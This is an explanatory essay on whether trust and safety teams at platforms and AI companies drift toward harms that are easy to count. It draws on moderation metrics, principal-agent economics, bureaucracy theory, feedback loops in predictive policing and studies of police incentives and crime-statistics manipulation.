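# Do trust and safety teams favour harms that are easy to count over the most severe ones?

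## What would it mean for safety effort to drift toward harms that are easy to count?

Trust and safety is the name internet companies give to the staff and systems that find and act on abuse of their services, including the misuse of AI models. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford University course, distinguishes abuse from hacking, which makes a system do something its engineers never intended. An abuser hurts someone by using the system as designed, for instance by sending a threat that the service delivers as it should. The abuses the textbook covers range from spam and disinformation to terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children.

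A large platform splits trust and safety work among several groups. Policy staff write the rules, and moderators, some of whom work for outside contractors, apply them to individual posts. Engineers build detection software, data scientists estimate how much abuse gets through, investigators trace networks of offenders, and lawyers deal with the police and the courts. AI companies have built similar teams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its team Safeguards. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the team's specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The main difference is that a platform's staff mostly look at what users show one another, while an AI company's staff mostly look at what users ask a model to do.

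Trust and safety teams can't check everything. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, spent two years talking to six services, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and its report *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes review queues that nobody can realistically expect to clear. Companies therefore choose what to look for and in what order. Some people suspect that these choices drift toward violations that are easy to detect and count, and away from rarer, more severe ones. They can mean quite different things by this, some much easier to prove than others.

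### How a case moves through a company

Most cases begin with software. When someone uploads a file, the platform can compare its digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files and block publication if it finds a match. This technique, called hash matching, only detects copies, so for new material platforms use classifiers, which are trained models that score content or behaviour for the likelihood that it breaks a rule. Users and outside organisations also report content. Whatever a classifier or a user flags usually goes to a human moderator, although software often removes spam and some other categories of post automatically. The order of the queue matters because a post may stay up until a moderator reviews it. Ofcom reports that Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, ranks items by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how severe the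 harm could be.

If the moderator confirms the violation, the post comes down and the user may lose the account. The user can normally appeal, and a significant number of appeals succeed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 decisions.

Severe cases tend to take more steps to uncover. Stamos and colleagues describe one on a fictional app, SnickSnack, which is popular with young people and has just launched short videos. During a routine quality check, a manager notices clips of dancing children. The clips break no rule, but they come from a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts and have the same phrases and similar locations. Hash matching cannot find them because they are new, and the engineers have not had time to train a good video classifier. The manager reports the suspicion to an investigator, who finds that the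 accounts were registered with different phone numbers but all came from one mobile device. The investigator's manager then lets her read the private messages, in which the accounts' owner discusses meetings with the children and, at least once, a price.

This kind of work is an investigation, in which staff piece together one actor's conduct across messages, accounts or services. A company lawyer now reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for child exploitation reports, as US law requires. He also makes a referral to the FBI, meaning that the company itself decides to pass a user's case to the police. The investigator waits until the police are involved before disabling the accounts, and she preserves the evidence as she does so. All this work adds about a dozen accounts and one NCMEC report to the company's totals.

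OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, follows nearly the same sequence. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company closes all of a user's accounts if the offence is serious enough. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small subset of cases more deeply and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A message that looks harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern across several conversations. Anthropic deals with this partly by having software summarise single interactions and then examine the summaries for each account. It also has threat-intelligence staff who look for severe misuse that the ordinary detectors might miss.

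### What companies measure

Effort means the staff hours, engineering work and money that a company spends on a kind of harm. Outsiders seldom see it. They mostly see action counts, such as the number of posts removed, accounts banned or reports filed. This is partly because such counts come from the ordinary workflow and need no extra reviewing. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's trade body, says they are usually among the first metrics a team sets up for this reason. They also make good publicity, since a large number of removals suggests that moderators are working hard. But an action count measures output rather than effort. It can double without staff working any longer if spammers post twice as much and the filter catches it.

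The proactive rate is the share of actioned content that the company found before any user reported it. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the example of spammers sharing 10 million posts with the same malicious link. To use invented figures, suppose the company normally acts on 10 million items and finds 8 million of them first, a rate of 80%. If its filter also catches all 10 million spam posts, the rate rises to 18 million out of 20 million, or 90%, although detection has not improved. The rate also leaves out violations that nobody found. Facebook (2021) conceded that its proactive rate for hate speech, which had climbed from 23.6% to over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

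For that, the company relies on prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest calculates it each day:

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one. Nobody can label every item, so the company labels a sample and extrapolates. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook in late 2025.

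Prevalence is a better guide to harm than the action count or the proactive rate because it includes what the company missed, but it works badly for some of the gravest abuses, partly because they are rare. If 1 view in 1,000 breaks a rule, a simple random sample needs about 384,000 labelled views to estimate prevalence to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence. If 1 view in a million does, the sample needs about 384 million. Dobi and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by sampling more heavily where a risk model gives high scores, then correcting for the uneven sampling. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4.

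No sampling method helps, though, when the harm does not depend on an audience. TSPA calls view counts a poor measure for human trafficking, because traffickers try to avoid being seen. The messages that mattered in the SnickSnack case may have had one reader each, and the same is true of most chatbot conversations.

### Easy to count and grave are separate scales

A legible harm is one that is easy to detect, classify and count. Severity is how much damage one instance of a harm does to the people it affects. Known child abuse images are both legible and severe, since hash matching finds them immediately and every copy is serious. Commercial spam is legible and mild. Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child, is severe but hard to detect, because each message may look friendly and the conversation often moves to another app before anything explicit happens.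 A veiled insult that only the sender and a colleague understand is mild and almost impossible for a stranger to classify, and few people would want moderators to spend long on it.

Figures that Ofcom collected give a rough indication of how much harms differ in how easy they are to count. At the end of 2022, fully automated tools accounted for 99% of Pinterest's removals for spam and 3% of its removals for self-harm and harmful behaviour. The comparison is rough because some of the gap may reflect a decision to have people look at self-harm cases.

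Even a single picture can be easy to count but hard to rate for severity. A filter recognises nudity well. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, written when he was Facebook's vice president of analytics, pointed out that a nude photograph does more damage when a man posts it to take revenge on a woman who left him, and that Facebook would move such a case up the queue. The added harm comes from the history between the two people, which the filter cannot detect.

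The usual reference on how severity and ease of counting relate in practice is a remark in TSPA's training material that "the most prevalent abuse types are not the most severe". It gives spam as an example and adds that the most severe harms are generally less common. The remark reflects practitioners' experience and comes with no data. It also concerns how often harms occur, not how easily a team can detect them, and a rare harm with a good fingerprint list can be easy to detect and count. Still, if the remark is right, even an excellent team will report far more minor violations than grave ones.

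Time spent on an obscure harm can also make it easier for software to find and count. After the SnickSnack case, for example, the staff recommend new classifiers so that they won't have to rely on a manager's hunch next time.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that safety teams favour countable harms could mean that most of the actions they take are against minor violations. It could mean that minor violations also take up most of their hours and money. The strongest version is that teams divide their effort badly, so that moving an hour of work from one kind of harm to another would prevent more harm.

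The count claim is the easy one to test. The test needs only enforcement totals by category and a rough ranking of the categories by severity. If the most severe categories had the highest totals, the claim would be false. However, these totals are not always public. For example, Anthropic gives no breakdown by type of abuse for its 11.4 million bans.

Testing the effort claim would require timesheets, budgets and engineering assignments, sorted by kind of harm. Companies could produce some of this, since TSPA describes calculating the cost of moderation from review time and reviewers' pay. It also warns that putting a price on each kind of review creates an uncomfortable tension between money and protecting users. European law already requires companies to disclose a little. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* lists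 moderation teams, removals and account terminations among the things that providers must report on, under templates in force since July 2025. Team size is a closer measure of effort than the number of removals, but it settles the effort claim only if one also knows which harms the staff work on.

Counts of actions are a bad substitute for measures of effort, because automation can produce many actions with little work. If one engineer at a company maintained a filter that removed 10 million spam posts a year, while twenty investigators produced 300 referrals, spam would make up 99.997% of the actions but under 5% of the staff time. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matches and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child at imminent risk. The 193 may well have taken more staff hours than the 12,614, but the totals don't show whether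 they did.

Misallocation is even harder to show, because it depends on what the next hour of work would achieve. A team might be right to spend most of its time on minor violations if that work prevents a great deal of harm and extra hours on grave cases would mostly achieve little. Another team might spend nine-tenths of its time on grave cases and still do better by reallocating a few hours. Spam is also hard to judge from the outside. Users see little of it partly because filters block it, so its apparent triviality doesn't prove that a company could safely stop working on it.

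Good evidence would therefore come from a company that changed how it divided its staff. If it moved people from spam to investigations and total harm fell, by some reasonable estimate, that would support the misallocation claim for that company, while level or rising harm would weaken it. Records of how often investigations succeed, and what they prevent, would be nearly as useful. Showing drift would also require figures from several years, because one year's division of effort cannot show which way it is moving.

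### An hour on spam or an hour on grooming

Whether a team is misallocating its effort depends on how much harm an hour of each kind of work prevents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an hour of work on spam removes 200 posts, each of which would have done 0.01 units of harm, so the hour prevents 2 units. A grooming investigation takes 40 hours and prevents 500 units if it succeeds. If 1 investigation in 10 succeeds, the average investigation prevents 50 units, or 1.25 an hour, and the team should stay with spam. If 1 in 5 succeeds, the average rises to 2.5 units an hour, and the team should move people from spam to grooming investigations. The break-even success rate is 16%.

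So a grooming case can be 50,000 times as bad as a spam post, and an hour spent on spam can still avert more harm. The severity figures are open to dispute, and Schultz thought Facebook could sort harms into priorities but not compare them numerically. If a successful investigation averts 1,000 units of harm instead of 500, the break-even success rate drops to 8%, and investigating averts more harm than working on spam at either of the success rates above.

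Many small harms can also outweigh a few grave ones. On the same numbers, a million spam posts do as much damage as 20 successful investigations prevent. Ofcom gives the example of two posts waiting in a queue. One is almost certainly very harmful, perhaps extreme hate speech, and 100 people an hour are seeing it. The other is probably only moderately harmful, but it has gone viral and gets 10,000 views an hour. Assuming the second post is in fact moderately harmful, reviewing the first one sooner prevents more harm only if each view of it does over 100 times as much damage. Some abuse is easily that much worse, but plenty of ordinary rule-breaking is not.

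The team in the example doesn't know how often its investigations succeed, and it can find out only by investigating. Ten investigations take 400 hours, in which the same people could have averted 800 units of harm by removing spam. If one of the ten succeeds, the team still hardly knows the true rate, because that result has a 39% chance of occurring if the rate is 1 in 10 and a 27% chance if it is 1 in 5. At a rate of 1 in 5, investigating would be the better use of the team's time, but there would still be an 11% chance that all ten fail, and a manager with only that record to go on might well close the unit.

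## Why might effort follow what can be counted?

Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have described several ways in which well-meaning people can end up favouring harms that are easy to count. A manager could close an investigations unit after ten failures without thinking spam is worse than grooming, simply because the spam team reports thousands of removals a week and the investigators have nothing to report. The causes described include bonuses, limits on what a manager can see and the statistics of rare events, and each would shift effort in a different way.

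### When pay depends on one task out of two

The standard economic account comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A trust and safety worker is in a similar position if she divides her week between removing spam, which her employer counts, and investigating grooming, which it doesn't.

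Let s be her hours on spam and g her hours on grooming. She earns a fixed salary plus a bonus b for each hour's worth of spam work that shows up in the count. Her effort costs her C(s + g) in fatigue and lost leisure, so only the total matters, and an hour of one task tires her as much as an hour of the other. Leaving out the salary, which she gets anyway, she chooses s and g to maximise

b·s − C(s + g)

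Suppose she currently spends some time investigating grooming. If she moves an hour of it to spam, s + g stays the same, so the work is no harder for her, but her pay rises by b. She therefore gains by moving hours to spam until g reaches zero. This holds for any bonus above zero, so a bonus of one cent would end her grooming investigations just as a bonus of $100 would.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed salary and, within that limit, don't mind how they divide their time. A worker with no bonus will therefore follow instructions about how to divide it. If her job is worth nothing to the employer unless she does some work on grooming cases, a flat salary is better for the employer than any bonus for spam, even when the spam count is accurate.

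Both assumptions are extreme. The two kinds of work are not perfectly interchangeable, and a platform that only removed spam would still do some good. Holmstrom and Milgrom also solve a milder version, in which one more hour on spam leads the worker to cut k hours from grooming. If an hour on spam averts B₁ units of harm and an hour on grooming averts B₂, the best bonus depends on

B₁ − k·B₂

With the earlier figures of 2 units an hour for spam and 2.5 for investigations, the expression comes to 0.75 if k is 0.5. A bonus still makes sense, but a much smaller one than if the tasks did not compete. If k is 0.8, the expression falls to zero and the employer should pay no bonus. A noisy count reduces the best bonus further, because it makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck. Work on one task can also help with the other, which makes k negative and justifies a larger bonus. In the SnickSnack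 case, for example, the first clue came from a routine quality check.

If this mechanism is at work, effort should shift most towards easily counted harms where rewards are strong and the same people handle both kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the tasks that are easiest to monitor into one job and the hardest into another, so that a bonus for the first cannot draw time from the second. Many large platforms already have separate investigators. But an executive still decides how many people each team gets, and if her promotion depends on removals, she has the same incentive to favour countable work when assigning staff as a worker has when dividing their time.

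The paper's evidence is about contracts, not how workers spend their time. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, since employees usually work under weaker incentives than independent agents. It also suggests that sensible employers anticipate the problem and weaken the incentives. Pay would therefore shift trust and safety work toward what can be counted only if a company set its bonuses badly, or if managers had to answer to people outside the company who reward removals.

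Two maxims from the 1970s describe a related problem. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they will corrupt both the number and the activity it is supposed to track (Campbell's law). The British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control (Goodhart's law). Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. The multitask problem can arise without such cheating, as when a company reports an honest spam count but puts less effort into investigations.

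### What a manager can see

Even without bonuses, managers have to judge whether staff are doing well. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs (what staff do) and outcomes (the results of that work). *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (Natsios, 2010) sets out the four resulting types, with the examples shown in the table. The last column applies the types to trust and safety.

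| Type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Government example | Similar trust and safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration | Filtering spam |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace safety agency | Removing hateful posts |
| Craft | No | Yes | Army Corps of Engineers | Investigations after which the police report an arrest |
| Coping | No | No | Police department | Investigations after which the company hears nothing |

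A company can count the spam it removes and can tell from prevalence whether users see less of it. It can count the hateful posts it removes too, but it can't easily tell whether removing them prevented harm. An investigator's work is harder to judge. Two weeks spent reading one man's messages may be careful work or a dead end, and after a referral the company may never learn whether the police found a child in danger.

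Wilson warned that managers of production agencies may, "by plan or inadvertence", give most of their attention to the outcomes that are easiest to measure. Natsios thinks this happened at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which he once ran. Health programmes grew from about 6% of the American foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance, which he considers more important in the long run, received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan.

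Natsios attributes much of the shift to the ease of measuring infections and deaths. But he also notes that nobody lobbies in favour of disease, whereas governance reform threatens powerful people in the countries that receive aid. The growing programmes also saved children's lives. If the money did move because the harm was easy to count, it moved toward a harm that was also severe, much as hash matching directs effort toward known child abuse images.

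Managers do not always give in to this pressure. When USAID planned a chain of health clinics in Afghanistan in 2001, Natsios was under heavy pressure to produce quick results, and his staff told him that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. The agency built the clinics anyway. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26%, though other things in the country had also changed.

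Managers who can't see results often count activity. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, observed that substitute measures of police performance are almost always measures of process, such as response times and arrest rates, which may have nothing to do with crime or public order. Arrest quotas are a familiar result. A referral count would be the equivalent for a safety investigator, encouraging her to send the police five weak cases instead of one strong one. Wilson's typology suggests that effort could drift toward what can be counted within an investigations team, as well as between investigations and spam.

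Some evidence from foreign aid suggests that this style of management does most damage where results are hard to measure. An analysis in the Stanford Social Innovation Review found that agencies that left more to the judgement of field staff kept up their performance better as countries became less predictable, and that hard-to-measure tasks accounted for the difference. However, agencies were not assigned a management style at random, so other differences between them may also have mattered. Few studies have tested the typology itself. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (Resh and Cho, 2019) classified more than 20,000 stated objectives of American federal agencies by whether an agency could take credit for meeting them, but it used the results to study what kind of leader suits each type, not where agencies put their effort.

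### The data loop

Detection software can also shift effort toward harms that are easy to count. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the usual process, in which engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled, then use feedback on what it flags to build the next version. A harm with thousands of confirmed cases therefore gets a good classifier, which finds thousands more, while a harm with a dozen confirmed cases gets a poor one or none. Moderators' choices can add to the imbalance. *Venire* (2024), which proposes a system for sending some cases to panels of community moderators, points out that moderators choose which cases in the queue to decide. Their past decisions are therefore not a random sample of the queue.

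In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied how far such a loop could go when software sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime. They imagined an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. Every day a police officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of that colour.

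Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. If x is the second district's share of the balls, the next ball added will be in its colour with probability

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is larger than x whenever both colours are present. At x = 0.5, it is about 0.524. The second district's share therefore tends to keep growing, and in the long run it gets every patrol, although it has only about 52% of the crime. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn can settle on almost any split, depending on the starting balls and early luck. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data on drug use in Oakland, California. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the busiest district, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

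The long run can be extremely long, though, when the rates are close. An urn that starts with ten balls of each colour and has rates of 10% and 11% would typically need billions of finds before the district with the higher rate had 90% of the balls. If one district's rate is twice the other's, about 900 finds are enough. The loop should therefore matter most when an hour of looking turns up far more of one harm than of another, as is likely with spam compared with grooming. Severity doesn't affect the loop, since every find adds one ball.

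Unlike a police patrol, a platform can run dozens of classifiers at once. It is short of labels and engineers' time, but it can move these elsewhere when a mature spam filter stops improving. Reports from the public also help. In the urn model they bring patrols closer to the true crime rates, though not all the way. However, the model assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, which often isn't true online. A groomed child may not realise that anything is wrong, and Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they went looking for and that rare harms produce too few reports to monitor.

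Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. If an officer spends 90% of her days in one of two districts, the software should discard 90% of the crimes she finds there and 10% of those she finds in the other. A safety team could similarly give less weight to each case it finds in the areas where it looks hardest. The team would then have a fairer picture of how common each harm is, but it would still have to decide how much each harm matters.

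Language models weaken the loop because staff can write the rules into a prompt without first collecting a labelled training set. In principle, a team could immediately start looking for an abuse it has never caught. But past cases are still useful. The moderation system in *Case as Judge* (2026) needs no training, but it relies on a library of earlier decisions. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds, and new ones come from the moderation logs. Before using a language model's labels to measure prevalence, Pinterest checks them against labels from its own experts. A team therefore still needs confirmed cases to test its prompt, and it may have almost none for a rare abuse.

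### Thirty million views for one case

Rare harms are hard to count even when past choices haven't skewed the data. If 1 view in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain 10 violations on average, and usually between 4 and 16. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the problem exists. If the rate is 1 in 10 million, a sample of the same size will contain no violations 99.9% of the time.

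To see how large a sample the team would need, let p be the prevalence and n the number of views it checks. Each view has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, so the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np). For a 95% chance of at least one violation, the chance of finding none must be 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

If 1 in 10 million views contains a violation, the team needs to sample about 30 million views, which would contain three violations on average. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each view would need about 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

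If a team checks n views and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident only that prevalence is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean views, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 violating views a day on a service with a billion daily views.

Software can label more views than people can, but as a harm gets rarer, false alarms come to outnumber real cases. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when prevalence is 1 in 1,000, a labeller that wrongly flags 1 harmless view in 1,000 produces about as many false detections as true ones. At 1 in 10 million, the same labeller would raise about 30,000 false alarms in a sample of 30 million views and catch, on average, at most three real cases. If risk-weighted sampling like Pinterest's raised the share of violations in the sample elevenfold, the team would need fewer than 3 million views instead of 30 million, but this would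 only work if the risk model could already detect the harm.

A company that sets its priorities by prevalence can therefore overlook a harm because it is rare. Pinterest's system alerts an employee when the weekly prevalence of a violation changes by more than a set amount, which depends on how small a change the company can reliably detect. Such an alert can't detect a harm that never appears in the sample. We would therefore expect the company to neglect all very rare harms, whether severe or trivial. The problem is much smaller for a team that also follows up individual leads, because one credible message from a parent can start an investigation without any estimate of prevalence.

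### Law, scandal and conscience

The law also influences where a company puts its effort. In *Content Moderation Futures*, a study based on workshops with 33 practitioners, Blackwell (2025) says that growing legal liability helped turn moderation into a profession. One example is the American copyright law of 1998, which required companies to set up formal procedures for handling possible infringement. Copyright infringement is fairly legible, because the owner can point to the file, but few people would consider a pirated song as serious as grooming. The duty to report child abuse images, by contrast, draws effort toward a grave harm. Legislators have to define an offence clearly enough for a court to recognise it, so legal duties will tend to favour legible harms, whether or not they are grave.

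Legal duties can also use up time that staff would otherwise spend on work that is harder to define. Natsios complains that USAID faced stiff penalties for breaking its overseers' rules and none for failing to talk regularly to officials and business people in the countries it was trying to help. He quotes a colleague who had asked staff returning from Africa in the late 1980s how they spent their weeks. She said that routine requirements took up almost all of their time. She was recalling informal conversations from about a decade earlier, so her account is better evidence of how staff felt than of how they divided their hours. The threat of penalties may also encourage online companies to report too much.

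Press attention more often favours severe harms. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* recalls Wilson's example of the American drug regulator, which was reluctant to approve medicines whose side effects might bring public denunciation. Blackwell quotes an earlier description of trust and safety teams as "most often born in a crisis". One would therefore expect effort on a grave harm to jump after a bad case becomes public. But reporters need a victim they can identify and a company they can blame. A patient injured by a dangerous drug makes a clearer story than one who died waiting for a good drug to be approved.

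Fear of scandal should therefore prevail when outsiders can trace a grave case back to the company. If neglecting grooming gives a platform a 2% chance each year of a scandal costing $50 million, even a company that cares only about money should be willing to spend up to $1 million a year to remove the risk. But if the offender moves the conversation to another app before the abuse begins, the first platform may never be publicly linked to the case. Its expected loss could then be close to zero, even though the child suffers just as much.

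The threat of criminal liability should be strongest when the law names the offence, prosecutors can prove what the company knew, and particular executives could face charges. But if a company can be punished for failing to report abuse it has found, and not for failing to look for it, it has a strong reason to handle known cases carefully and little reason to search for new ones. Searching harder could even increase its legal risk, because each discovery creates another duty to report.

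Staff may also do grave work because they care about it, and the multitask model can allow for this. Suppose the worker gets a personal satisfaction V(g) from the hours she spends on grooming cases. She will then keep moving hours from grooming to spam only until

V′(g) = b

Her last hour on grooming is therefore worth exactly as much to her as the bonus she gives up for it. If the first few hours on a case matter a lot to her and later ones matter less, a small bonus will shorten her investigations without ending them. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same condition for employees who do private business during working hours.

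Conscience should therefore matter most where bonuses are small and staff control their own time. Wilson similarly wrote, in a passage quoted by The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), that government officials who are free to choose respond to their workload and their colleagues' expectations, and sometimes to their own convictions. An investigator who picks her own leads has some of that freedom, but the typical outsourced moderator has very little because, according to Blackwell, he reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds to decide each one.

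## What happens when police are judged by numbers?

Police chiefs have to divide officers between offences much as safety managers divide moderators and investigators, and economists have studied the consequences since the early 1990s. Their work concerns two effects that are easy to confuse but can occur separately. Effort displacement occurs when work on one kind of offence draws resources away from another, as when a detective spends the afternoon writing traffic tickets. Crime displacement occurs when offenders respond to increased enforcement by moving to another place, method or service, as when a dealer starts selling two streets away. The suspicion that safety teams favour harms that are easy to count concerns effort displacement, but crime displacement also affects how much good their enforcement does.

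### Drug arrests and burglary in Florida

In 1984 Congress gave local police a share of the property they helped federal agents seize in drug cases. Benson (2009) argues in *Escalating the War on Drugs* that this gave police departments a financial reason to move officers onto drug cases. Drug arrests rose from 5.6% of all American arrests in 1980 to 13.1% in 2006. At a meeting in 1994, someone asked two senior officers from a Florida sheriff's department whether they would choose a case likely to bring in a large seizure over one likely to produce several arrests. They said no, but about an hour later they came back and said they had talked it over and would probably choose the seizure.

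If officers moved to drug cases, burglars and thieves should have had less to fear. Benson, Kim and colleagues (1992), in *Is Property Crime Caused by Drug Use or by Drug Enforcement Policy?*, tested this with data from Florida's 67 counties in 1986 and 1987. They measured each county's drug enforcement by drug arrests as a share of all arrests, and allowed for the size of the local drug market, incomes and the number of police. A 1% rise in the drug share went with a 0.199% fall in the chance that a property crime led to an arrest. Each 1% fall in that chance went with 0.826% more property crime. Together these give

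0.199 × 0.826 ≈ 0.164

or about 0.16% more property crime for each 1% rise in the drug share. In a county where drug arrests went from 10% to 11% of the total, which is a 10% rise, property crime would be about 1.6% higher.

Benson reviews several later studies that repeated the test with other data.

| Places and years | Crimes studied | Extra crime for a 1% rise in relative drug enforcement |
|---|---|---|
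| 67 Florida counties, 1986–87 | Property crime | 0.164% |
| 296 Florida police jurisdictions, 1987 | Property crime | 0.109% |
| 67 Florida counties, 1994–97 | Serious violent and property crime | 0.18% |
| 274 Portuguese municipalities, 1996 | Property crime a year later | 0.015% |

The Portuguese effect is about a tenth the size of the others, so the Florida figures may not hold elsewhere.

Another problem is that the share of arrests made for drugs doesn't measure the share of police hours spent on them. Suppose a county makes 100 drug arrests and 900 others. The next year several burglary detectives fall ill and it makes 100 fewer property arrests, with no change in its drug policing. The drug share rises from 10% to 11.1% and the chance of arrest for property crime falls, as they would if officers had moved from burglary to drugs. Benson also cites two economists, Shepard and Blackley,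 who avoided this problem in 62 New York counties by counting drug arrests per resident. They never found that more drug arrests went with significantly less crime, and sometimes found that more drug arrests went with more crime. But worsening crime may well lead a county to make more drug arrests.

Other economists, led by Jonathan Caulkins, objected that a city can staff drug enforcement by hiring more police instead of taking officers off other work. Benson replied that the number of state and local police grew by 44% between 1980 and 2003, while drug arrests grew by 189%. He conceded that this doesn't prove his point, since the extra officers might have made all the extra arrests.

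Kantor and Kitchens studied the same 1984 law but found that crime fell by about 17% in places where it let police keep more of what they seized than state law had allowed. Drug arrests in those places rose by about 37%. Road deaths also rose, apparently because police were enforcing traffic laws less. Benson and a co-author had noticed a similar pattern in Illinois in the late 1980s but did not analyse it statistically.

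Both sides therefore think that money drew police effort toward drugs, but they disagree about which work police cut back. If Kantor and Kitchens are right, police cut back on traffic enforcement, which deals mostly with minor violations that are very easy to count. People seem to have died as a result. Likewise, a safety team can't assume that its work on minor violations prevents only minor harm.

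Florida also ran short of prison space. Admissions for drug offences rose from 1,620 to 15,802 in six years, and many of the new prisoners had mandatory minimum sentences, so the state released other people early to make room. Prisoners typically served at least half of their sentences before 1987, but only a third on average by the end of 1989. When one agency changes its priorities, it can thus use up resources that other agencies need. Similarly, a platform that sent the police thousands of weak referrals might use up detectives' time.

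### Towns that live on fines

Some American cities rely on their police for revenue. Goldstein, Sances and You (2020), in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*, examined 5,935 municipalities in 2007 and 2012. They compared the share of each municipality's own revenue that came from fines, fees and forfeitures with its clearance rate, the share of crimes for which the police charge or otherwise identify a suspect. The revenue share averaged 2%. The money usually goes to the city and not to the police department, but city politicians appoint the police chief and can influence the department.

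Among cities in the same county, each additional percentage point of revenue from fines was associated with a 0.18-point lower clearance rate for violent crime. At that rate, a city that raised 12% of its revenue from fines instead of 2% would solve about 2 fewer violent crimes in every 100. The result is only just distinguishable from chance, and the same comparison shows no clear effect for property crime.

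Cities that fine heavily may also differ in ways that make crimes harder to solve. Goldstein and colleagues tried to account for this by using commuting times, because longer commutes give the police more drivers to stop. If commuting affects clearance rates only through fines, it can be used to estimate the effect of fines. This method puts the effect at 6.1 points instead of 0.18. Taken literally, that means the city that relied on fines for 12% of its revenue would solve 61 fewer violent crimes in every 100.

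An effect that large is hard to believe, and the method may explain it. Doubling the average commute raises the share of revenue from fines by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but is associated with a clearance rate about 1.4 points lower. The method attributes that whole difference to the small rise in the share from fines. If long commutes lower clearance rates for any other reason, perhaps because fewer neighbours are at home to see a crime, the estimate will be much too high. The comparison within counties is less ambitious but more believable.

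The data from Goldstein and colleagues don't show that specialisation protects investigations. They do report that the result comes mainly from small cities, where police forces average 20 officers, who handle everything from speeding to assault and can easily switch between tasks. This would fit the multitask model, in which separate jobs protect the work that nobody counts. However, the estimates within counties are nearly the same for small cities (0.23 points) and large ones (0.20 points). The estimate for large cities is much less precise, and the true figure could be zero or could be bigger than the one for small cities.

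Goldstein and colleagues also had no record of how officers spent their time. They point out that residents who resent the fines may stop helping the police, and detectives could then solve fewer crimes even if they worked just as hard.

### Making the figures look better

New York's police commanders came under pressure over a different number, the crime rate. In 1994 the department introduced CompStat, a system of weekly meetings at which commanders were "ruthlessly accountable" for crime in their precincts, according to an article from the Manhattan Institute. In *NYPD's Compstat*, Eterno and Silverman (2010) studied whether middle managers felt pressure from the system to lower their crime rates, and whether they thought it made the statistics less accurate. With a colleague, they then surveyed 1,770 retired officers anonymously for *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2014), to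 compare those who had served under CompStat with those who had left before it.

Rutgers' review of *The Crime Numbers Game* gives figures from a survey of 1,962 police retirees. Of the 871 who had served under CompStat, about half said they personally knew of manipulated crime reports. Of those, more than 80% knew of at least three cases in which someone had rewritten a report to make the offence look less serious or had deliberately not taken a complaint.

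That makes roughly 350 people, which is too many to dismiss. But several of them may have had the same incident in mind, and retirees with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, so the survey can't show how many reports were false. The Manhattan Institute article disputes the idea that New York's record fall in crime was not real. It could be right even if every retiree told the truth, because commanders may have improved their figures a little while crime fell a lot.

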